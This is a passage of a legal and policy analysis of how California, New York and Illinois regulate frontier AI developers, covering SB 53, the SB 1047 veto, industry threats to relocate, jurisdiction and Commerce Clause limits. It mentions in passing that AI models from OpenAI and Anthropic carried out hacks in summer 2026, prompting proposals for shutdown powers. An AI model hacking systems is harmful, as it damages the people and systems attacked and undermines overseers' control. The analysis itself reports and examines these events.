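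This matters mainly for private lawsuits and for other state powers, such as the Attorney General's authority over charities. SB 53's fines fall on the company, not its officers.

### Whether a sales rule could do the same

Those who attribute California's power to its market have a good reply, which is that a sales rule can also set conditions on how a product is made, as the state's pork rules do. California could require developers to file their training plans, keep proper records and agree to answer questions before their models could be sold in the state. Constitutional limits aside, such a rule would apply wherever the developer was based. It would remove most of hosting's advantages in timing and general jurisdiction, but leave those in internal use and access to individuals largely intact.

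The weakest argument for hosting is that it lets California act before a model is released. A company that plans to sell a model in the state would have to meet the conditions for sale from the first day of training anyway, because adding missing tests or records later would be very expensive. Hosting still helps when a developer abandons a model before release or when waiting is dangerous. A court order against people in San Francisco could stop a training run that day, while a sales ban would only reduce the company's profits later. But SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaches its safety duties, so California would need other legal grounds for such an order.

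General jurisdiction supports this case slightly better because it isn't a rule about products. But *Mallory* shows that a state can require companies to accept similar jurisdiction as a condition of doing business there. A home state's remaining advantage is that it needs no special statute and faces no challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

A sales rule is harder to apply to a model that a company only uses internally, because the model isn't for sale. The state could widen the rule and bar a company from selling anything to Californians if it runs unassessed models internally. That would be a serious threat to the hypothetical company, which could lose $1.2 billion a year, but it wouldn't affect a laboratory without Californian customers. It would also go far beyond the pork precedent, because it would be like banning a farmer's pork over how he keeps other pigs that he never sells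 in California.

A rule for companies that sell in California could make them promise to produce their records and current managers, but it couldn't make them produce a researcher who resigned last year or a contractor who has stopped responding. If that researcher lives in Oakland, a California court can order her to testify even if her former employer no longer sells anything in the state.

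## The case that hosting the companies weakens the state

The third view of California's position is that officials who depend on an industry for jobs and revenue will go easy on it, which gives the companies leverage over the state. The researcher in Oakland also pays income tax to California. If her employer moved to Austin and she went with it, the state would lose a taxpayer as well as a witness. Colorado has much less to lose when it writes an AI law, because its residents mostly buy from the leading developers rather than work for them.

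### Exit, voice and the power of investors

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice. The Nigerian railway, one of his cases, stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, leaving nobody to complain. But Hirschman also thought a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could still leave. Loyalty, in his account, keeps people complaining for a while before they go.

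On this account, a developer in San Francisco is well placed to influence state policy. It can complain in Sacramento as a large employer, and officials know it could move to Texas. If it did move, it could no longer threaten to leave, and it would lose much of its influence in Sacramento.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials in a market economy look after business without being asked, because private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. A government can forbid companies to do things, but it generally can't order them to build a laboratory or hire people, so it has to offer inducements. Voters punish officials when jobs disappear. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he added that the punishment for an unwelcome rule is automatic. Companies invest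 less because investing has become less profitable, whether or not anyone intends to harm the government.

The two arguments call for different evidence. If Hirschman's mechanism is at work in California, companies should be threatening to leave and officials should be responding, whereas under Lindblom's there may be no threats, only bills that nobody introduces. This makes Lindblom's argument hard to refute, as critics have noted. One of them, David Vogel, who coined the term "California effect", pointed out that American business lost many fights over regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He argued that business is strongest when the public worries about the economy and weaker when people take prosperity for granted.

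### What California would lose

California relies heavily on personal income tax. The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of it, according to AP's *Proposed billionaires' tax in California rattles Silicon Valley, entangles Gov. Newsom* (2026), and the state's budget is nearly $350 billion. California taxes capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at the same rates as wages. Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so when share prices rise, the state collects more from those workers and from everyone else who sells at a profit.

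In May 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, warned that a surge in revenue from AI-related companies was hiding a lasting deficit (Webster, *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits*, 2026). The office's annual outlook in November, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), opens with a chapter on stock market risk. The office expects a shortfall of about $2 billion next year. A year earlier, it had projected an $18 billion shortfall for the current year. *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to tax revenue from the AI-driven boom.

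The forecast deficits then grow to about $15 billion in 2028–29 and almost $20 billion two years later, according to Riquelmy's *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*. If share prices crashed during 2027, the deficit would be around $35 billion a year, more than the state's reserves could cover. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that the budget Newsom signed in June largely depended on AI revenue to put off major health care cuts. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January 2027 and will have to find that money elsewhere or let the cuts happen.

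These large numbers reflect California's dependence on the stock market more than on where companies are based. A dentist in Fresno who sells Nvidia shares at a profit owes California the same tax wherever Nvidia has its head office. Corporate income tax doesn't depend much on location either. Since 2013 California has taxed most multistate companies according to the share of their sales made in the state, so a developer that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would still owe roughly the same amount. The state would mainly lose the income tax of the people who left.

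Suppose the hypothetical company's 3,500 Bay Area employees earn an average of $600,000 each, including shares, and pay 10% of it to the state. Their tax, *T*, is then $210 million a year. That is about 0.06% of the budget, so the state could manage the loss of a single company. Ten such departures would cost it $2.1 billion a year, about the size of next year's projected deficit.

A governor also has to guess how likely a departure is. If *q* is the chance that a rule makes the company move, the expected loss is *q* × *T*. At 5%, the expected loss is $10.5 million a year, and at 50% it is $105 million. The company knows far more than the governor about *R*, its cost of moving, and has an incentive to understate it. A bluff can therefore work even when moving would be extremely expensive.

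*R* and *T* also tend to rise together, because a company with thousands of well-paid staff in the Bay Area is hard to move and its departure would hurt the state. Both those who think hosting strengthens California and those who think it weakens the state point to these staff. They disagree mostly about whether the company would leave and whether officials believe it would.

Newsom takes this kind of loss seriously where taxes are concerned. After a health care union proposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets and technology leaders threatened to leave, AP reported that he was working to defeat the proposal because he feared an exodus of wealth. But a tax on residents is the easiest kind of rule to escape by moving, so his opposition to it is weaker evidence of how he views AI safety bills, which may still apply to a company after it moves. Voters were less worried, at least about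 existing taxes, and in November 2026 they made the state's higher income tax rates on top earners permanent.

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta also lobbied against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, said it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

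Kwon's sentence is a prediction about engineers and entrepreneurs in general. He did not write that OpenAI would move if Newsom signed. At most, the sentence hints that the company might leave, and OpenAI would not have to follow through on a hint.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He never mentioned companies leaving, and the closest he came was a reference to "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

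There is reason to doubt that the stated objection decided the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and developers. The main difference was how much the law required of them. At the time of the veto, Wiener complained in a statement on the California State Senate website that the governor had faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Public opinion doesn't explain the veto either, since Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov poll that month in which nearly 80% of voters backed the bill.

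Newsom may have vetoed the bill for several reasons besides fear of an exodus. Senior Democrats in Congress opposed it, and he was already a likely presidential candidate. Some academics thought it would discourage companies from releasing models openly. He may also have thought the rules were premature, since he appointed a panel of experts the same day to advise him on better ones. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that the bill covered any company doing business in California, which supports Wiener's point about its reach. If Newsom understood that, he had little reason to fear that existing companies would move because of the bill, though he might still have worried about where founders would start the next ones.

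Anthropic got further by asking for specific changes to the bill in the summer of 2024, many of which Wiener adopted. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the company then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic used voice without publicly threatening to leave.

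### How SB 53 became weaker

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the strictest duties in the first, including the shutdown capability and the yearly outside audits. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) also lists safety procedures before training among the dropped duties. Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote in September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

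It is hard to connect any of this to a particular threat to leave. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group all opposed SB 53, but the objection it quotes from the Leadership Group is about undue burdens on innovative companies. In 2025, OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed leaving California, but over the state's scrutiny of the company's restructuring rather than over SB 53.

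A simpler explanation is that Wiener wanted a bill Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed the strict version, and ZwillGen notes that SB 53 draws extensively on the report of the expert panel he set up afterwards. If fear of losing the industry influenced the veto, it could also have shaped SB 53 without anyone repeating the warning, as Lindblom would expect. But the events are also consistent with Wiener learning from the veto what Newsom would accept.

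### The companion chatbot bill

The Los Angeles Times made the most direct claim that threats to leave had worked. *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* (Wong, 2025) reported that technology companies had told politicians to back down from restrictive AI rules "or they'll leave", and that to activists the tactic appeared to have succeeded. Its main example was Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. The bill passed both houses comfortably in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October.

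PYMNTS reports that companies said the bill would encourage them to expand outside California and even to move their headquarters. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said, "They threaten to hurt the economy of California." His group sponsored the bill, so he is not a neutral source, and neither account names a company that made the threat.

The industry was also doing a lot of ordinary lobbying. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the first half of the session fighting this and related bills, according to an advocacy group's count cited in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. TechNet ran social media advertisements urging the public to ask for a veto. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical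 Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

Newsom's own explanation was that AB 1064 was so broad that it might stop minors from using AI tools at all. That is plausible, because no developer can easily promise that a chatbot can't say anything harmful, and with penalties of $25,000 per violation a cautious company might well have shut out everyone under 18. Newsom also had a milder alternative, SB 243, which he signed. Tech Policy Press concluded, correctly, that he had largely sided with the technology groups, but he may have done so because he found their argument about the bill's text convincing. The threat to leave made little sense as a response to AB 1064, because a company that moves out of California must still follow the state's rules on products sold there.

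### Laws passed despite the warnings

California continues to regulate AI, but the number of laws it passes is a crude measure of whether it will impose expensive requirements on developers. Newsom signed 17 AI bills in the 30 days before he announced the SB 1047 veto (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Many of them dealt with deepfakes and other particular uses of AI, and none required a developer to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it. CalMatters (2025) described the following year's output as a barrage of laws, often in watered-down form.

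The companies don't always oppose regulation either. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 weeks after announcing that he would move SpaceX to Texas over a California law about gender identity in schools. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen that law, and on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on advanced AI, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Support for SB 53 is weak evidence of the state's strength, since the law placed little burden on its supporters. Requests for stricter rules are harder to reconcile with the idea that the industry uses its importance to avoid regulation.

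Events in 2026 fit this view even less well. In September, after the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to require several measures that SB 1047 would have imposed, including a way to shut models down. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a change of position and attributes it to public alarm. The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends mandatory independent testing, power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on using AI to design more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,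 Anthropic releases*.

The Legislative Analyst's Office published its warning about AI stocks on the same day, so California's officials proposed their strictest rules yet just when the budget depended heavily on the AI boom. Fiscal dependence evidently doesn't prevent a governor from asking for costly rules when voters are frightened. Vogel made a similar argument against Lindblom.

These are still only proposals. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week to prepare agencies for bills that four lawmakers had drafted, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature first meets on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli told KALW, in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability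 and* (2026), that the speed of any AI bill will probably depend on Becerra's priorities. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra promises to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority into law". He will keep or break that promise in the same weeks that he presents his first budget.

### Telling a threat from ordinary lobbying

A company's threat to leave has succeeded only if officials weakened a rule because they thought the company would otherwise go, and its arguments, donations and advertisements alone would not have persuaded them. A warning followed by a veto is not enough evidence to show this.

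The case would be stronger if a named company had told officials what it would move and which rule would make it do so, and stronger still if emails or testimony showed that the governor's staff believed the company. It also matters which rules the state gave up, because threats to relocate should work best against rules that a company can escape by moving, such as duties that apply only to laboratories in the state. SB 1047 and AB 1064 were not rules of that kind, and the industry defeated both, which points towards lobbying, honest disagreement or a vaguer worry about future investment as the explanation.

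New York is another fair test, because it has the same lobbyists and offices of several leading developers but the headquarters of none. Its legislature passed a frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and to align much of the text with SB 53. So the industry could get a bill softened in a state where no leading developer had a headquarters to move. New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum fine than California's, which fits the idea that the companies' home state is gentler on them. But New York legislated second and could build on a law the companies had already accepted, so the difference is weak evidence at best.

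## Whether California's AI laws depend on where a company is based

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as worded, binds developers headquartered in other states, as New York's does. The text of SB 53 in AGORA never mentions a company's headquarters, and no clause makes coverage depend on training or selling a model in California. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) made the same observation when it compared the two laws. A company's location matters only when California has to enforce the act against a company that won't comply.

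### Who counts as a frontier developer

SB 53 covers frontier developers, defining one as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The computing threshold for a frontier model is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The $500 million revenue test for large developers applies to a company "together with its affiliates".

None of these definitions refers to a place. The revenue can come from anywhere, so a French developer that earned $600 million entirely in Europe would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started a big enough training run in France. The same is true of Alibaba in Hangzhou, even if it never offered the model to an American. The wording therefore covers a Chinese company's dealings with Chinese customers, although the legislature probably didn't mean to regulate them and California would have little means of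 doing so.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing developers use, estimates that two xAI models exceed the act's threshold of 10^26 operations. It puts Grok 3 at between 4 and 5 × 10^26 and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. xAI had released both before Newsom signed the act. These estimates contradict some commentary claiming that no model has reached the threshold, which would leave the act with nobody to regulate. Developers rarely publish the true figure, but Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 would have to be at least four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

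A rough calculation supports this. In late 2024 xAI had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second for the whole cluster. At that rate, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The threshold is a less reliable test of individual models. Epoch judged that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A company remains a frontier developer if any model it has trained exceeded the threshold, but the duties to publish safety documents apply only to its frontier models. A very capable model trained with less computing could therefore be exempt from those duties. The act reduces this risk by counting the computing used to train the model the developer started from, as well as fine-tuning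 and other later training.

### What ties each duty to the state

A large developer must publish its safety framework on its own website and follow it. The framework must cover all of the developer's frontier models, including any it trains or sells only abroad. This duty applies even if the developer's only connection to California is that people there, like people anywhere else, can read the framework online.

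The transparency report is due when a developer makes a new model available to "a third party", and the third party can be anywhere. If OpenAI released a model only in Japan, it would still have to publish the report on its website, at least on a literal reading.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services their summaries of risks from internal use, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it. Both duties can cover events outside California. A summary would have to cover a model that staff use only in London, and the definition of a critical safety incident doesn't depend on where anyone died or was injured. The 24-hour warning about imminent danger may not go to a California authority, because the developer has to alert whichever authority is appropriate. For an attack under way in Chicago, that would presumably be the police or the FBI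 there.

The office may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is roughly as strict. A developer that told the office it was choosing this route could then satisfy this part of the act without sending California any incident reports, because the federal rule doesn't have to require them. New York offers developers the same option but requires copies of the reports.

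Penalties are different because the Attorney General has to win them in court. The court needs jurisdiction over the company, and the state then has to collect the money. Neither is a problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, which are based in California and have offices and bank accounts there. The Attorney General could sue a developer in Paris only if the claim were connected to the company's business in California. If the company lost and had no American assets, the state would probably never collect the fine, since courts generally refuse to enforce foreign governments' penalties.

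SB 53 mentions physical places in its whistleblower rules, which refer to workplaces and the counties where employees can go to court, and in a clause about local government. That clause overrides any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco might otherwise have had some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based there.

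### How a court might read the silence

When a law doesn't say where it applies, California's courts presume that the legislature meant to regulate only conduct inside the state, unless the law's wording, purpose or history shows otherwise. This rule for interpreting statutes is separate from the constitutional limits on state power.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered overtime claims by instructors from Colorado and Arizona who trained Oracle's customers, sometimes in California but more often elsewhere. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in the state. It refused to apply California's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked in other states, even though Oracle had its headquarters in California and had largely decided there not to pay them for it. A California headquarters was therefore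 not enough to bring everything the company did under California law.

The presumption would rarely help a developer in San Francisco challenge SB 53. Its staff are in California when they write the framework, train the model or fail to send the report, so the state is regulating local conduct. A developer in Austin would have a better argument. The Attorney General could reply that the breach happened in California, where the report should have arrived, or that the developer had released its model to Californians, and could point out that the act tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would probably accept these arguments if Californians used the model, but probably not if the act covered the developer only because of the size of its training run and the developer had no other connection with the state.

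On this narrower reading, a company could be sure of escaping SB 53 only by giving up both its operations and its users in California. It would therefore comply as long as the cost of the rule (*C*) was less than the combined cost of losing the market and moving (*M* + *R*). The hypothetical company would gain little by moving only its head office to Texas.

Leaving California might help the company with models it never releases. Suppose it also moved its laboratory to Austin, trained a model there and let only its staff in Texas use it. SB 53 has no location requirement, so its text would still require a summary of the risks, but the company could argue that everything about the model had happened in Texas. It couldn't have made that argument while the laboratory was in San Francisco, because the state's claim to supervise internal use is much stronger when the use takes place in California.

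### Laws that depend on users

SB 942, California's law on labelling AI-generated media, takes the more familiar approach of naming the state in its definitions. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the law's formal title, covers image, video and audio generators that have more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and are "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state". Their makers must embed hidden labels in what the systems produce and offer a free tool that detects that output.

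Cooley's *California's New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency* (2024) points out that the users counted toward the law's one-million threshold can live anywhere. An image generator with 990,000 users in India and 20,000 in California would qualify. A San Francisco company that blocked Californians from its generator would have no obligations under the law, while a Paris company that let them in would have to comply. California's leverage under this law comes entirely from access to its market.

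The legislature postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 for each day of a violation, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, more than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue.

The parts of the law that take effect later use other triggers. From 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download to Californians must not knowingly host systems that leave out the labels. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have duties for new devices produced "for sale in the state". The amendment that added these rules also covers social media platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. Its definition of these services, like the definitions in SB 53, does not refer to any location.

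The legislature may have left California out of SB 53 through loose drafting, not because it wanted the law to apply everywhere. It also left California out of the definition of a large platform, in a law that names the state several times. This weakens the argument that SB 53 should be read literally because the legislature wrote California into SB 942 but not into SB 53.

California's law on training data also depends on where users are. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians. That law has no minimum number of users. SB 1000, a bill that would remove the minimum in SB 942, was waiting for a vote in the Assembly on 10 August 2026, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes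 operative*.

A law that applies only when the public can use a model can't cover a model that only employees use. To supervise such a model, a state has to regulate the developer, as SB 53 does, or the place where people build and use the model.

### New York's version

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The version that DLA Piper described in 2025 also took computing cost into account and covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output. The amendment dropped both provisions.

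Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has a clause limiting it to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge.

The clause makes little difference to publicly available models, because any chatbot that New Yorkers can use is deployed partly in New York. It matters more for models used only inside a company. The RAISE Act doesn't apply to a model that only a developer's San Francisco staff can use, but it probably does if a team in the developer's Manhattan office helps to train the model or uses it for coding. New York can therefore regulate an internal model only if people or computers in the state are involved in developing or using it, whereas most of the leading laboratories are in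 California.

New York also gave its regulator more powers and resources. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers fund the office in proportionate shares. Every two years they must also file a statement naming their main owners, the addresses of their headquarters and any New York offices, and three people the state can contact. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

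A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, which the office can impose after a hearing without going to court. That comes to $365,000 a year, a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. The list of contacts may be more useful than the fine, because New York has to make the company name someone who will answer its questions, while California can find the people responsible for a model in San Francisco. California's act doesn't require registration, so the state keeps no official list of the companies the act covers.

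### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind, and the first to require yearly independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its thresholds are again the same as SB 53's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

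The territorial wording of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a mixture of the other two laws' wording. The act requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State", but its sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no such words. Read literally, it would require a company that kept its models out of Illinois to hire an auditor but not to file a statement. That may be a drafting accident, and an Illinois court would probably require some connection with the state before enforcing the audit.

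Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum fines are the same as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law, unlike New York's, also protects whistleblowers.

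The audit required by Illinois law gives the state a way to oversee developers based elsewhere. The developer hires and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer can require that they be read on the developer's premises and can restrict copying. An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois law may therefore spend weeks in a San Francisco office reading documents that California officials have no power under SB 53 to inspect.

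The developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions, and Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, so they don't see everything the auditor sees. The audit tests whether the developer has followed the act's transparency rules and its own procedures, and those procedures may be weak. Still, Illinois has written the strictest rule, even though it has the least claim to host the industry.

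### Making rules and enforcing them

New York and Illinois have shown that a state can write safety rules for frontier developers without hosting their headquarters, and that those rules can be at least as strict as California's. The companies have enough reason to pay attention because the state's residents use their models.

The two states copied long passages of SB 53 almost word for word, but New York's legislature had already passed its first, stricter bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California influenced the final wording of New York's law more than it influenced the state's decision to legislate.

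Supporters also expect the three laws to reinforce each other. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that the three states have roughly 20% of the US population and, by lawmakers' estimate, 40% of the country's AI market, enough to create a de facto national standard. The 40% may count AI companies in these states as well as customers. If the hypothetical company makes half its sales in the United States, leaving all three states would cost it about $2 billion a year in profit based on the population share, or $4 billion based on the lawmakers' estimate. Leaving only Illinois, which has nearly 4% of the population, would cost it less than $400 million. That is about a third of California's $1.2 billion, but surely far more than an audit costs.

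Hosting developers might also make a state's AI law easier to enforce, but New York and Illinois can't yet provide evidence either way because their laws are not in force. The difficulty for other states would come in a contested case. If the Illinois attorney general suspected a developer of hiding an incident from both the state and its auditor, the state could sue the company over its business in Illinois, but would generally need a California court's help to question an unwilling former employee who lived near San Francisco. California's attorney general could go to that court directly.

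The table below sorts the laws by what brings a company under them. "Location" means that people develop or run a model in the state. None of these laws uses a company's headquarters as a trigger, so the table does not list it.

| Law or part of a law | What brings a company under it | Type of trigger | In force from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, safety and reporting duties | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No in-state trigger | 1 January 2026 |
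| SB 53, whistleblower rules | Being a frontier developer that employs staff responsible for critical safety risks | Workplace, though the text doesn't say where | 1 January 2026 |
| California's training-data law | Making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians | User | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Offering a companion chatbot to users in California | User | 1 January 2026 |
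| SB 942, AI media generators | Making a system with over 1 million monthly users that the public can reach in California | User | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 942, download sites | Hosting AI systems that Californians can download | User | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 942, cameras and phones | Producing devices for sale in California | Sale | 1 January 2028 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | Location, workplace or user | 1 January 2027 |
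| SB 315 (Illinois), disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in Illinois | Location, workplace or user | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois), frameworks, audits and incident reports | The same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 | No in-state trigger | Incident reports from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

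## How the Constitution and federal policy limit each kind of leverage

Illinois can require a developer in San Francisco to hire an auditor, and California's SB 53, as worded, binds a developer in Austin. The main limit on state laws that reach developers in other states is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

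The most serious charge against a state law is that it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. New York once barred dairy farmers in other states from selling milk there for less than the minimum price it guaranteed to its own farmers, and the Supreme Court struck that rule down in 1935. SB 53 gives no such advantage to local companies. California would be open to that charge if it exempted laboratories in the state or fined developers for moving away.

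A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although packing them elsewhere was cheaper. The AI equivalent would be a rule that developers may sell in California only if they run their safety tests in the state. California therefore can't easily use access to its market to keep laboratories from leaving.

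Companies have also claimed that the Constitution forbids extraterritorial laws, meaning laws that govern conduct outside the state. Courts disagree about how much of that rule still exists.

### The pork case

California forbids the sale of whole pork from pigs confined so tightly that they can't turn around or stretch their limbs. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued and lost, five votes to four, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

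The groups conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law that has the practical effect of controlling trade outside the state. All nine justices rejected that argument, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the older decisions the groups relied on, including the milk case, were really about discrimination. He added that virtually every state law has some effect outside the state.

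The justices split over *Pike*:

| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the Constitution almost automatically forbid a non-discriminatory law that controls trade elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can a court weigh this law's benefits against its burdens? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
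| Should the lawsuit continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

The farm groups won a majority on both questions about *Pike*, whether they had alleged a heavy burden and whether a court could weigh it against the law's benefits, but they lost because only four justices agreed with them on both. A developer with good evidence of a heavy burden could do better. Sotomayor and Kagan rejected the claim only because they thought the groups had failed to allege such a burden, while Barrett objected that no court could compare farmers' costs with a moral concern for pigs. The benefits of an AI safety rule are avoided deaths and damage, which are easier to compare with money. More judges might therefore be willing to weigh the rule's benefits against its burden, but those benefits would also strengthen the state's case.

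### The art case

California's Resale Royalty Act required sellers of fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the seller lived in California or the sale took place there. Artists and their heirs sued two auction houses and eBay for unpaid royalties. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck out the words about where the seller lived. The judges disagreed about how far to go, and Graber, Reinhardt and Berzon each wrote an opinion.

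Judge Susan Graber, writing for the majority, held that a state can't regulate a sale that takes place wholly outside it, wherever the seller lives. She gave the example of a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The act required a royalty on that sale even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never had any connection with California.

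Judge Stephen Reinhardt agreed that California couldn't tell New York auction houses how to handle sales in New York, but he thought it could require its own residents to hand over part of the proceeds from those sales.

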